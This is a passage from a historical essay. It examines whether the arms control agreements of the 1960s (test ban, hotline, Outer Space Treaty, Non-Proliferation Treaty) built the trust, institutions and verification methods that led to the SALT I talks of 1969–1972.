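Moscow became more willing to talk in the first half of 1968, while the two governments were completing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One possible reason, from outside arms control, is that Johnson restricted the bombing of North Vietnam at the end of March, which opened the way to peace talks in Paris. In *Politics in the Soviet Politburo and the Czech Crisis*, an essay for the CIA, Linden (1968) suggests that this helped Kosygin win an argument with more conservative colleagues over whether to negotiate on nuclear arms.

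The United States also gave up more by restricting the bombing than by signing the Outer Space Treaty. It reduced military pressure during a war, and North Vietnam might have exploited the pause. If any American action persuaded Soviet leaders that Johnson was serious about better relations, this is a good candidate. But it may equally have removed a political embarrassment for Moscow without changing anyone's opinion of American honesty. The CIA labelled the essay speculative, and Linden worked largely from Soviet speeches and newspapers.

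The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 is a harder test. Soviet leaders had invited Johnson to Leningrad the day before, so he had good reason to think worse of them afterwards. If the planned talks had rested mainly on trust, they should have collapsed.

Instead, both governments tried to save the missile talks. In September Johnson told Thompson and Rostow to ask Dobrynin about starting them at the highest level, and the Soviets replied positively. Rostow reported in mid-November that Moscow was "clearly ready to go". He thought that Soviet leaders, like the Americans, wanted to carry the momentum on missiles into the next administration and create a better setting for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Later that month Rusk and Clark Clifford, the secretary of defence, advised Johnson to go ahead. Clifford warned that Nixon's team might need a year to get ready.

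Charles Bohlen, one of the State Department's leading Soviet specialists, worried that a summit would seem to condone the invasion and weaken American efforts to strengthen NATO. In the exchanges the Office of the Historian describes, the officials who favoured a summit cited momentum as their reason and did not say that Moscow had proved reliable.

Linden had expected the invasion to strengthen opponents of détente in Moscow and put Kosygin's projects in doubt. The positive Soviet replies that autumn suggest that interest in missile talks extended beyond Kosygin and other moderates. Opposition from President-elect Nixon finally stopped the summit. Nixon let Moscow know that he "seriously objected", and Kissinger told a Soviet official that a meeting before the inauguration would serve only as propaganda to embarrass the new administration. Johnson's White House gave up in December, when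 Moscow had still not given a firm answer on the dates the White House had proposed.

### Nixon's doubts about Soviet intentions

Nixon did not begin by assuming that Moscow would keep its promises. Under a policy known as linkage, he and Kissinger tried to make progress on arms depend on Soviet help with other problems, above all Vietnam. Soviet help in ending the war would have been valuable in itself and also the kind of costly step that Kydd describes. Dobrynin rejected the connection at his first meeting with Nixon. Nixon agreed to open SALT that November without the help he had asked for.

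Bowen's account of the American preparations is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust had made talks possible. At a meeting in June 1969, Kissinger said that analysing the effects of possible agreements mattered more than guessing at Soviet motives. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a member of his staff, added that if a package was acceptable to the United States, "we would not need to care about the Soviet motives". The next month Laird warned Kissinger that it was very risky to believe one knew another government's pattern of behaviour.

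Nixon cared about Soviet motives and thought SALT might reveal them. In July he wrote to Gerard Smith that Washington did not know whether Soviet leaders shared its premises, and that part of Smith's task was to find out. In September Kissinger described those leaders to Nixon as "highly suspicious, unimaginative and extremely conservative". In April 1970, after the first round in Helsinki, Nixon still believed that the Soviet system placed no constraints on cheating.

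In the discussions that Bowen quotes, none of these men cited Soviet conduct under the test ban or the Outer Space Treaty as a reason for confidence. They might have taken that record for granted, and a president with Nixon's anti-communist reputation had little reason to praise Soviet honesty. But the officials were arguing directly about how far to rely on Soviet intentions, so this is where one would expect to find evidence that trust had grown.

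Bowen argues that the negotiations themselves persuaded Nixon and Kissinger that Moscow was sincere. Brezhnev kept discussing offensive limits even though he mainly wanted an agreement on defences. He also agreed to postpone the question of American nuclear weapons based within range of Soviet territory, although his own military objected. In Bowen's view, American officials believed him because he was risking his political position at home.

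That sequence matches Kydd's theory quite well, but the concessions large enough to be informative came during SALT, not before it. Bowen's evidence also allows the less generous reading that American officials trusted Moscow because they needed an agreement. By 1970 they had begun to think they needed one more than Moscow did.

### Small agreements that came out of SALT

On 30 September 1971, eight months before the Moscow summit, Rogers and Gromyko signed two more confidence-building measures in Washington. Working groups from the SALT delegations had prepared both. One added two satellite circuits to the hotline. In the other, on nuclear accidents, each government promised to improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to notify the other at once of any unexplained incident that might risk nuclear war. Each also agreed to announce in advance any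 planned missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

When Moscow accepted the hotline, it refused to give advance notice. The accidents agreement later gave Washington a limited form of that notice, but by then the two governments were already negotiating about the missiles themselves. The original hotline may have made it easier to propose a better one, but Moscow still had not accepted advance notice when SALT opened six years later.

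## Whether offices, working habits and means of verification carried over

When SALT opened in 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other little more than they had in 1963. But by then they had arms control specialists, experience bargaining with each other, and satellites that could count missile silos. If the small agreements supplied any of these, they could have helped SALT even if each government expected the other to cheat.

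### An agency with a treaty to write

In 1960 the State Department gathered its diplomats who supported a test ban into a small disarmament unit. They moved to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) when Congress created it on 26 September 1961. The agency's director advised the president directly. Goodby, who worked on the test ban at ACDA, describes the agency in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*.

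In the summer of 1962 ACDA's staff drafted two treaties, one banning all nuclear tests and requiring inspectors, and one that allowed underground tests and required no inspectors. The Committee of Principals spent most of its time on the inspection rules in the first draft and passed the second with little discussion. American and British delegates presented both at Geneva on 27 August, and the Soviet government rejected them at once. When Khrushchev accepted a partial ban in July 1963, negotiators in Moscow started from the second draft and finished in eleven days.

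Goodby thinks that without ACDA the decisions behind the treaty would probably have been delayed until Kennedy's presumed second term, because the larger departments had other priorities. He is praising his own agency, and he gives similar credit to pressure from the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan. But the dates do support the smaller claim that ACDA had a text ready when Moscow changed its mind, although hardly anyone in Washington had expected the change.

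ACDA also worked at the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which the superpowers had agreed to set up in 1961. Its members were five NATO countries, five Warsaw Pact countries and eight nonaligned countries, though France stayed away. The American and Soviet delegates co-chaired it. During the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, William Foster and the Soviet co-chairman, Alexei Roshchin, worked out wording in private, subject to approval from their capitals, before showing it to the other delegations. When Moscow would not sponsor a joint draft in August 1967, the two governments submitted identical texts separately.

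This way of working would have suited missile talks, but the two governments did not use it for them. They exchanged missile proposals through ambassadors and letters between leaders, as the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency records in its history of the Johnson years.

Foster raised the subject early. Nazarkin, in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, traces SALT to consultations that began in 1964, and quotes Dobrynin's memoirs on a lunch with Foster that January, five days before Johnson proposed his freeze. Foster argued that both countries could do without a large missile defence, which would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. Nazarkin, a later Soviet arms negotiator, believes that this reasoning eventually reached the Soviet leaders. If so, it took a long time, since Kosygin was still telling reporters in London in February 1967 that a defensive system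 was not a cause of the arms race.

### How Washington prepared its missile position

The Committee of Principals brought the same departments together on every arms control question. The secretary of state chaired it, and the members included the secretary of defence, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the heads of ACDA, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission. Their deputies handled some of the work.

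When the committee discussed the missile freeze in 1964, ACDA was more willing than the CIA or the Pentagon to rely on American intelligence to detect cheating. The committee never settled how many inspections the United States would need. Officials wanted to hold back the number for bargaining, and they disagreed about how much cheating intelligence could detect.

The agencies were still arguing about verification when the Principals met on 14 March 1967. ACDA wanted to limit missile defences, land-based missiles and missile submarines, and to check compliance by unilateral intelligence, which required no Soviet help. Adrian Fisher told the meeting that this was adequate. The Joint Chiefs disagreed, at least for any agreement that went beyond fixed systems on land. The CIA shared their reservations, although it knew better than most what American satellites could see. The dispute was partly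 about how much an agreement should cover, because satellites can find a silo more easily than a mobile missile.

The meeting ended without agreed terms, but the administration decided to propose talks. Nine days later, Thompson took Gromyko an offer that followed ACDA's view on verification. The president and his advisers had therefore stopped making inspectors a condition for talks while the military and the CIA still had doubts.

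ACDA circulated a new staff study on 11 April 1968, before Moscow had agreed to negotiate. It recommended starting with a freeze on missile launchers, and judged national means of verification adequate for several important limits. Fisher then chaired a working group that turned the study into a negotiating position. At a meeting on 7 August, Rusk told senior officials that their job was not to find reasons why an agreement was impossible. He also suggested a joint American-Soviet commission to keep the situation under review, so that a government with a complaint would have an option short of abandoning the treaty.

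Johnson approved the position that month. Much of it resembles what Nixon signed four years later.

| Subject | American position, August 1968 | SALT I, May 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ICBM launchers | Freeze | No new launchers started after 1 July 1972 |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missiles | Included in the freeze | Not covered |
| Missile submarines | Freeze | Ceilings, with some growth allowed in exchange for older launchers |
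| Mobile land-based missiles | Banned | Not covered, after Washington withdrew its proposed ban |
| Missile defences | Equal numbers of fixed launchers; mobile land-based and sea-based systems banned | Two sites and 100 launchers each; mobile land-based, sea-based, air-based and space-based systems banned |
| MIRVs and bombers | Not covered | Not covered |
| Verification | National means, after an attempt to get more | National technical means |
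| Questions about compliance | Rusk suggests a joint commission | Standing Consultative Commission |

The similarity suggests that Johnson's officials had worked out much of the American position in SALT I before Nixon took office. It is weaker evidence that the small agreements helped, because the 1968 paper was written to prepare for missile talks, and two groups of officials looking at the same missiles with the same satellites might reach similar terms independently. The paper is connected to the earlier agreements through the people involved. Fisher and Foster had led ACDA's work on the test ban, and the committee that argued over missiles had also argued over inspections in 1962.

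ACDA's history records one direct use of an older document. In late 1968, the Pentagon wanted to remove the word "equal" from the principles under discussion. Other officials replied that the United States had already accepted the idea in the Joint Statement of Agreed Principles, a 1961 US–Soviet paper on general disarmament. The plans for general disarmament had failed by then, but the statement still limited what wording Washington could reject. However, it was not one of the four small agreements.

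ACDA officials wrote this history without using other departments' archives, so it may overstate how central the agency was. But it also records several of the agency's defeats. In October 1968, for example, Fisher urged Rusk to recommend opening the talks immediately, and Rusk declined to pass the advice on to Johnson.

### Nixon's panel and private channel

Nixon replaced Foster with Gerard Smith, who also led the American delegation in Helsinki, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Began*. Fisher left in March 1969. In July the administration set up the Verification Panel to judge whether American intelligence could monitor Soviet compliance with possible agreements. It soon became the main forum for every technical question in SALT. The panel had met nearly fifty times by October 1972, according to the Office of the Historian,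 which also counts seventeen presidential directives on the delegation's instructions.

The panel started with questions that the Committee of Principals had debated for years. Under a planning paper released by the CIA, each agency had to say, with reasons, whether unilateral intelligence would be good enough to keep American forces sufficient under various agreements. The panel also discussed subjects other than monitoring. In the White House staff record *Verification Panel Meeting, October 31, 1969* (1969), Kissinger opens the discussion and officials argue over how to calculate American and Soviet deaths in a nuclear war. Much of the bureaucracy's expertise still reached the panel through the departments, but Kissinger, rather than the secretary of state, now controlled the meetings.

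Smith tried to continue the earlier approach. In June 1969 ACDA drew on old files to propose that the two countries "stop where we are" in both offensive and defensive weapons. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, traces the idea to Johnson's proposals of 1964 and 1967. But Smith also wanted to ban MIRVs, while Nixon and Kissinger wanted to deploy them, and ACDA lacked the power to get its proposal adopted.

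The private channel between Kissinger and Dobrynin is stronger evidence against the influence of the arms control offices. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger offered to accept an ABM agreement if Moscow started no new ICBM launchers while the two sides negotiated a formal limit on offensive weapons. By 10 February Dobrynin had confirmed that the Soviet leadership accepted the idea in principle. Secretary of State Rogers, Secretary of Defence Laird and Smith did not know that the channel existed. According to Garrity and Mahan, Nixon met Rogers that February partly so that he could later claim to have consulted him. At the meeting Nixon mentioned only "writing a letter or something".

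Nixon and Kissinger thus settled the basic exchange in SALT I without the specialists, but they still needed the specialists to turn it into a treaty and left the details to the delegations. Negotiating both in private and through the delegations caused confusion. Kissinger was angry when the Soviet delegation in Vienna formally proposed something he had already rejected in private.

Some experienced people remained at both levels. Thompson, who had taken Johnson's proposals to Gromyko in 1967, joined the American delegation. So did Raymond Garthoff, who had helped to write a State Department paper on freezing strategic forces in January 1967. Dobrynin had been involved the longest. He had discussed missile defences with Foster in 1964, missile talks with Thompson in 1966 and a possible summit with Rostow in 1968 before he began bargaining with Kissinger. Even the channel that avoided ACDA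 therefore relied on a diplomat with seven years' experience of the subject. But most of that experience came from talks about missiles, and would have existed without the Outer Space Treaty.

Nixon remembered the test ban chiefly as a political success. In the recorded conversations of early 1971, he often mentioned how much credit Kennedy had gained from it, though he and Kissinger thought little of its strategic value. The example may have made an agreement more attractive to him, but it gave him no guidance on how many launchers to allow.

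### The Soviet side in 1969

Moscow set up its main decision-making body for arms control, a Politburo commission known as the Big Five, only when SALT was about to begin. *The Big Five* (Savel'yev and Detinov, 1995) dates the commission to 1969. Savel'yev and Detinov took part in Soviet arms control decisions from that year until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, so they are well placed to know when the commission began, but less so to describe what came before it. The commission's five members represented the party leadership, the defence and foreign ministries, the KGB, and the military and scientific establishment. A lower-level group, the Little Five, later coordinated the work of their staffs.

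The small agreements had not needed such a body. The Foreign Ministry could negotiate over a telegraph line or a ban on weapons in orbit without knowing much about Soviet missiles. For SALT the government had to decide which missiles it could give up, and the General Staff held the information needed for that decision. CNA (2024), an American research organisation, describes the General Staff's Main Operational Directorate as the centre of Russian expertise on nuclear planning since the Cold War. The presence of its officers at arms control talks is a sign that Moscow is serious.

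In testimony that the National Security Archive has published, Dobrynin later told former American officials that Soviet diplomats did not know the names of their own country's weapons and used the American ones in their telegrams. Sometimes they could not tell what Moscow really wanted from a negotiation. He said that Soviet diplomats, officers and KGB men worked well together in delegations abroad but not at home, and he credited the "Commission of Five" with a great service. Most of this testimony concerns the later 1970s, after several years of SALT, so the gap between diplomats and officers was probably at least as wide in 1969.

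The Soviet military had probably influenced the debate over missile talks that Dobrynin described to Thompson in 1967, and the new commission gave officers a regular place in such debates. On the Soviet side, then, the prospect of missile talks led to the commission, and it is hard to see how the small agreements could have done so.

Sokov (2019) argues more broadly, in *Arms Control During Detente*, that détente began in 1969 because the balance of power was changing, and that earlier initiatives, including Kennedy's American University speech, had no lasting impact. The creation of the Big Five that year fits this view. But ACDA had already existed for eight years, and some Soviet diplomats moved from older subjects to SALT. According to the Office of the Historian, Oleg Grinevsky of the Foreign Ministry took part in talks with the Americans about peaceful nuclear explosions in April 1969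 and joined the SALT delegation later that year.

CNA expects some Russian military organisations to lose capacity and institutional memory when no agreements with the United States are active, which suggests that such continuity matters. If so, the treaties of the 1960s may have preserved skills in Washington that an inactive agency would have lost. Soviet officers took little part in those treaties and had less experience to preserve.

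### Why inspections blocked agreement

A government that signs an arms agreement wants to know whether the other side is cheating, but the information that would reassure it could also help it attack. In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call this a trade-off between transparency and security. They argue that it has prevented many agreements that would have benefited both sides.

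The problem can be put as a simple condition. Let *d* be the least access to its territory that a country must give before its rival can detect cheating in time, and *s* the most it can give without exposing its forces to attack. An agreement is possible only if

*d* ≤ *s*

Better sensors lower *d* because they reveal more from outside, and a narrower agreement lowers it because there is less to check. Forces that can survive an attack raise *s* because the enemy gains less from knowing where they are. All three changes took place between 1963 and 1972.

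In the early 1960s, *d* was high. American plans for general disarmament required inspectors to look for hidden weapons and factories. The Soviet government would let inspectors watch the destruction of weapons it had declared, but not search for others. It also rejected an American proposal to stop producing nuclear material for weapons. The 1964 version of that proposal would have had international inspectors visit declared plants while inspectors from the other side searched for secret ones. Soviet officials objected that this could reveal the size of their stockpile and endanger their security. The objection was plausible because their stockpile was still much smaller than the American one.

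The table applies the same reasoning to other proposals of the period.

| Proposed commitment | What the other side could detect from outside | Access still in dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | The explosions | None | Treaty in 1963 |
| No nuclear tests anywhere | Larger underground explosions, but some looked like earthquakes | Visits to suspicious sites | No agreement |
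| A freeze on the numbers and characteristics of strategic forces (1964) | Many of the launchers | Inspections whose number Washington never fixed | No agreement |
| No additional fixed missile launchers | Silos, including those under construction | None | Interim Agreement in 1972 |
| No MIRV test flights | The flights | Inspectors, at the insistence of the Joint Chiefs | No agreement |
| No MIRVs on deployed missiles | The missiles, but not the warheads inside | Inspection of the missiles | No agreement |

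Governments sometimes asked for inspectors for reasons other than inadequate sensors. Kieninger notes that the Joint Chiefs wanted inspections to enforce a ban on MIRV tests, although the evidence suggested that satellites could monitor one. They also wanted MIRVs, and may have found it useful to ask for inspections that Moscow was sure to refuse.

### The test ban without inspectors

The test ban shows how the two governments could avoid the trade-off. In 1958 Soviet and Western scientists agreed on an international system to monitor tests. After resuming tests in 1961, the Soviet government rejected that system and said no international control was needed. American officials gradually accepted that this was partly right, because several kinds of sensor could detect explosions in the air, in space or under water. Even the CIA, which doubted that anyone could verify a complete ban, thought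 the partial ban could be monitored satisfactorily.

Small underground tests could be mistaken for earthquakes, and a country might muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavern, where distant instruments would not detect it. At talks in New York in January 1963, American and British negotiators suggested that fewer inspections might be enough if the inspections were better. The Soviet side would discuss only the number it had already offered. The test ban treaty left out underground tests, so it needed no inspectors, and it contains no clause on verification.

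Relying on sensors also meant deciding how to handle ambiguous signals. In June 1963 American instruments picked up what might have been a Soviet atmospheric test. Thompson suggested a public statement and a message to Gromyko, but Macmillan advised silence and Kennedy agreed. The test ban, signed two months later, did not set up a body to discuss such signals, but SALT I later created one, the Standing Consultative Commission. Officials had had years to see the need for it, though Rusk suggested a commission in 1968 for a more general reason, to keep disputes from destroying a treaty.

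### How the superpowers came to accept satellites

In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory. Three months later the United States recovered its first film from a reconnaissance satellite, which Moscow had no ready means of shooting down. In 1962 Soviet diplomats at the United Nations asked for a rule against collecting intelligence from orbit, but that year the Soviet Union began using its own photographic satellites. Before the Moscow test ban talks in July 1963, Khrushchev told the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, that each side could now photograph the other from space.

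Soviet negotiators had also wanted to ban all military activity in space, which would presumably have included reconnaissance. They dropped this demand in 1963 so that the two governments could agree on weapons in orbit. The UN General Assembly's resolution of 17 October 1963 welcomed the two governments' intention not to put nuclear weapons in orbit and asked other states not to put them there either. Neither the resolution nor the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 mentions reconnaissance satellites, and taking photographs from orbit breaks none of the treaty's rules.

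The treaty helped SALT mainly by not banning reconnaissance satellites. If the Soviet government had held to its earlier demand for a ban, the United States would have had to choose between the treaty and its satellites, and would almost certainly have kept the satellites. But the treaty confirmed a tolerance that already existed. Khrushchev had accepted reconnaissance in practice more than three years before the treaty opened for signature, and the Soviet Union had satellites of its own that it wanted to keep using.

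SALT I went further. Both of its agreements prohibited interference with national technical means of verification and concealment that would impede them, though neither government had to change its current construction practices. The texts do not mention satellites, and the US government did not publicly acknowledge until 1978 that it photographed other countries from orbit. Part of the wording dates back to Johnson's January 1967 letter to Kosygin, which used the phrase "our national means".

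The agreements of the 1960s did much less than technology to solve the problem of verification. Satellites photographed Soviet silos whether or not Moscow had signed anything, so agreeing to verification by satellite revealed little that Washington did not already know. Protected silos and missile submarines also made it less dangerous for missiles to be seen. American officials may have learned from the test ban to leave out of agreements what they could not monitor from a distance. But in ACDA's account of the debates of March 1967 and summer 1968, they argued about what intelligence could detect and did not cite the test ban as a reason for confidence.

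The State Department's volume on Johnson's arms control policy was not meant to cover fully how intelligence gathering affected that policy, according to the Office of the Historian. A memorandum linking satellites to experience with the test ban could therefore still exist elsewhere.

Satellites also created a version of the trade-off for the monitoring country. The Verification Panel's planning paper asked when the United States could reveal a violation without compromising the intelligence that had detected it. A government that protests about a hidden silo reveals something about how good its cameras are. The Standing Consultative Commission let a government raise such a complaint in private, but it still had to decide how much evidence to show.

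MIRVs were hard to monitor from a distance. American intelligence could detect test flights but not the warheads on a finished missile, so a ban could be verified without inspectors only if it came before testing was complete. The United States made its first MIRV flight test on 16 August 1968, two days after senior officials had approved a SALT position that left MIRVs out. By June 1969 it had flown seven tests of the MIRV version of its Minuteman missile and planned 21 more over the following year. That summer, Nixon's first as president, satellites or radar could probably still have monitored a halt to testing, but the White House wanted the weapons.

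## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for the opening of talks

Johnson announced the missile talks on 1 July 1968, at the ceremony where the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. No other small agreement has as close a documented connection with SALT. The connection arose because the treaty was unequal: most of the world would give up nuclear weapons while five countries kept theirs.

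### What other countries wanted in return

The proposal that led to the treaty did not address existing arsenals. In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution that the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency treats as the starting point for the negotiations. The resolution called for the two promises at the centre of the treaty, not to transfer nuclear weapons and not to acquire them.

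Many governments did not want to give up the option of nuclear weapons permanently and get nothing in return. The draft treaty that the superpowers presented in August 1967 dealt with disarmament only in its preamble. A month later, Mexico proposed a separate article that would oblige the nuclear powers to act on disarmament. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, Burr traces the proposal to Mexican concern about "second class status".

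An ally made the same complaint to the Soviet Union. The Wilson Center's *If one tightens the screw to the limit* describes Soviet records of a March 1967 meeting in Moscow, where the Romanian leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, called the draft one-sided and wanted it tied more closely to disarmament. Kosygin asked where such conditions would end, and whether Romania also wanted universal disarmament and the closure of foreign bases. Brezhnev had some sympathy, complaining that the military took a quarter of state spending, mostly for nuclear missiles. But he valued the treaty mainly as a restraint on West Germany and would not hold it up to get disarmament too.

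### A promise to negotiate

In January 1968 the American and Soviet co-chairmen in Geneva put forward a revised version of Mexico's article. Several governments tried to strengthen it:

- Brazil wanted the nuclear powers to negotiate a nuclear disarmament treaty as soon as possible and pay the savings into a UN fund for developing countries.
- Spain wanted them to destroy weapons and delivery vehicles.
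- India wanted an end to the production of fissile material for weapons.
- West Germany wanted the preamble to list specific measures.

The co-chairmen rejected all of these. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency records that the only change they accepted in the article itself was a Swedish proposal to mention nuclear disarmament explicitly. They also agreed to hold a review conference every five years if a majority of the parties asked for one.

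In May the superpowers blocked each other's additions. American negotiators rejected a Soviet proposal, taken from Romania, to require negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear weapons. Soviet negotiators refused to name strategic missiles, although they had spoken well of the idea in the UN debate. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Directive Sent to Cde. V.V. Kuznetsov, Soviet Delegation, New York* (1968), the Politburo told Vasily Kuznetsov, the deputy foreign minister, that if other countries insisted on changing Article VI, he could offer refinements that "do not change its substance". Moscow's suggested wording covered the eventual removal of all nuclear weapons and delivery systems but included no limit on missiles in the meantime.

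The final text requires only negotiations "in good faith", so a government can comply by negotiating honestly even if it never agrees to anything. The duty applies to countries without nuclear weapons, such as Mexico, as much as to the United States. No body judges compliance, so a dissatisfied country can do little more than complain at a review conference. The preamble leaves the elimination of nuclear weapons to a future treaty on general disarmament (reprinted in International Peace Institute, 2010).

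Johnson acknowledged that the treaty did not limit any nuclear power's right to produce weapons, and presented it as a call for further negotiations that would advance "step by step". *Selected Key Documents from UK State Papers* reports that negotiators had shown relatively little concern about Article VI. Because its own drafters worried so little about it, the article could not have forced either superpower into missile talks.

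### The letters of May and June 1968

In January 1967 Rostow suggested to Dobrynin that curbing the strategic arms race might encourage other countries to join a non-proliferation agreement, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary* of its volume on relations with Moscow. The step-by-step account has the opposite order, in which a successful treaty made missile talks easier.

The argument became more pressing when the General Assembly took up the treaty on 24 April 1968. A week later the two governments proposed a resolution endorsing it, but the co-sponsors included only two black African countries and no Latin American ones. On 2 May Johnson sent Kosygin the letter he had approved two days earlier. According to the U.S. State Department's summary, Johnson proposed that they announce during the debate that they had agreed to begin negotiations on strategic missiles. He probably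 hoped this would win votes. On 13 May American and Soviet diplomats counted only 60 to 80 of the 124 delegations in favour of the resolution as it stood.

Kosygin took seven weeks to answer. In the meantime, on 20 May, Kuznetsov told a General Assembly committee that Moscow was ready to agree on steps to limit and then reduce strategic delivery systems. Delegates could take some encouragement from that, but he announced no talks. The superpowers instead won over the doubters by lobbying hard and accepting what their diplomats called "cosmetic changes" to the resolution and the treaty, after which 13 Latin American countries joined the sponsors.

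The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. According to TIME, Johnson then told the delegates that countries without nuclear weapons were "entitled" to demand progress on strategic limits. Kosygin had not yet agreed to negotiate.

Four letters, the first of them Johnson's proposal of 2 May, led to the announcement:

| Date | From | What the writer proposed or accepted |
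|---|---|---|
| 2 May | Johnson | Announce missile negotiations during the UN debate |
| 21 June | Kosygin | Hopes for a more concrete exchange of views "before long" |
| 22 June | Johnson | Announce an agreement to hold talks on 1 July |
| 27 June | Kosygin | Accepts |

On the day Kosygin accepted, Gromyko told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that the government was ready to exchange opinions on strategic delivery systems. On 1 July, after clearing the text with Moscow, Johnson announced that the talks would begin "in the nearest future" and cover both offensive missiles and missile defences.

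According to ACDA's history, Kosygin did not make an announcement of his own, although some accounts describe the announcement as coming from both leaders. Moscow instead published a memorandum of nine disarmament proposals. The third was an offer, in very general terms, to discuss limits on delivery vehicles with "interested States".

### Motive, deadline or occasion

The treaty gave Washington a motive. In September 1968, Rostow handed Dobrynin a draft list of four principles for the missile talks. One was that the superpowers' efforts to restrain other nations would be more credible if they limited their own missiles. Moscow accepted it. By then both governments had already agreed to talk, so the principle may describe a benefit they expected rather than the reason they had agreed.

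The 62 governments that signed that day must have decided to do so beforehand, so the announcement cannot have persuaded many of them. It could have influenced only governments still holding back, including Brazil, India, Japan and West Germany.

The missile talks went ahead because the superpowers had their own reasons to want them, as well as a wish to satisfy countries without nuclear weapons. Adrian Fisher of ACDA warned that most of those countries hoped the treaty would also lead to a comprehensive test ban and an end to the production of fissile material for weapons. Article VI covered both measures as much as it covered missiles. Yet in summer 1968 the Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed both, and for the first time in years the United States did not argue for either at Geneva. If the wish to satisfy other countries had been driving American policy, both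 measures should have advanced along with the missile talks.

Johnson had these reasons before there was a treaty to protect. In January 1964 he had proposed a non-proliferation agreement and the missile freeze in the same message. That supports the shared-causes account, at least on the American side.

There is better evidence that the treaty provided a deadline. On 21 June Kosygin was still offering only a hope. Six days later he had agreed to a public commitment, and the main change was that Johnson had named a day. Johnson's officials wanted the treaty signed by 1 July so that the Senate could approve it before adjourning in August, a reason unrelated to missiles.

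But Johnson had first asked for an announcement during the UN debate, and Kosygin had let that deadline pass. The 1 July deadline therefore worked only once Moscow was nearly ready, and it produced a promise to talk, with no date or place. It may have brought that promise forward by some weeks or months, but any time gained was lost when the invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks for more than a year.

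The ceremony might also have been just a convenient occasion for a decision the Soviet leaders had already made. The American broadcaster Bill Downs took roughly this view that day in *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, telling listeners that the Soviet general staff would have accepted neither the treaty nor the talks without the nuclear strength it had built up. This is plausible for the talks but does not explain the treaty, because Moscow had already voted for an Irish non-proliferation resolution in 1960, when it was far behind in nuclear strength.

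Soviet leaders also used the timing of nuclear talks to bargain over other subjects. On 20 June, the day before Kosygin's letter, the Politburo approved a reply to Washington about technical talks on peaceful nuclear explosions. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Extract from Protocol No. 86, Meeting of the Politburo* (1968) shows that the Politburo left the delivery date open because it wanted to use those talks to influence American policy on Vietnam and the Middle East. If the leaders viewed missile talks the same way, the seven weeks of silence may have had little to do with the treaty.

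### What Soviet archives would have to show

Two Soviet documents connect the treaty with missile limits. One is the speech that the Politburo approved for the Moscow signing ceremony, *Speech upon Signing the Treaty on Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. The speaker was to say that Moscow was issuing its memorandum because the treaty now obliged its members to negotiate on the arms race. He was also to call the test ban, the space treaty and the new treaty practical steps that would create better conditions for disarmament. The speech gives the step-by-step account in the Soviet government's own words, but it was written for a ceremony, and Soviet leaders had many foreign governments to impress.

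The other document is more persuasive because it was private. Kosygin (1968), in *Text of letter from Chairman of the USSR Council of Minister*, proposed that the talks begin in Geneva on 30 September, two days after a conference of non-nuclear states ended there. He also wanted to announce the date before the conference opened, perhaps on 22 August. Soviet diplomats may have found it easier to hold one meeting after the other, which would explain the starting date but not the early announcement. Kosygin seems to have wanted the delegates to know that talks were coming, and he may have preferred that they leave Geneva before the talks began. American officials feared that the delegates would make unacceptable demands on both superpowers.

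The letter shows that by August Moscow was arranging the talks with other countries in mind, but not why it had agreed to them in June. Published Politburo decisions seldom help answer such questions. The entry approving this letter, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Decisions of the Politburo of the Central Committee of the CPSU* (1968), confirms the text without giving reasons.

To establish whether the treaty was the motive, historians would need the papers behind the decisions, above all the advice that the Soviet foreign and defence ministries gave between 3 May, when Dobrynin received Johnson's letter, and 27 June. If it was the motive, that advice should recommend talks as a way to win signatures, especially West Germany's, or to quiet criticism. In April 1968 the Soviet leadership told the party's Central Committee that it would have to review its whole attitude to the treaty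 if Bonn refused to sign, according to a translation by the CIA (1968).

If the treaty only provided a deadline, the files might contain a draft answer that put off any commitment and that someone replaced after Johnson's letter of 22 June. If they contained a decision from before May to negotiate, with instructions to wait for a suitable moment, that would show the ceremony was merely a convenient occasion. Both could be true, since Soviet leaders might have decided in principle in the spring for military reasons and still have chosen July to help the treaty.

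Until such papers appear, the main evidence about Soviet thinking after the announcement is Rostow's report of November 1968, in which he listed helping the treaty among Moscow's motives. But he described those motives as similar to Washington's, and he was writing to a president who wanted a summit.

### Ratification and the opening in Helsinki

SALT opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, a week before the Soviet Union ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 24 November. Nixon ratified it the same month, according to the Nixon Foundation's *President Nixon and Non-Proliferation* (2016). Soviet ratification was therefore not a condition for opening the talks, though the dates are close enough to suggest a bargain.

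The delay had more to do with West Germany. TIME's *Improving the Atmosphere* explains that the United States was waiting for the Soviet Union to ratify the treaty, and the Soviets were waiting for the West Germans. In early 1968 Roshchin, the Soviet co-chairman in Geneva, had told Foster privately that his government would not ratify until West Germany did. In the end it settled for a promise to sign, which Willy Brandt, the new West German chancellor, made in November 1969. The Soviet Union ratified four days before he signed.

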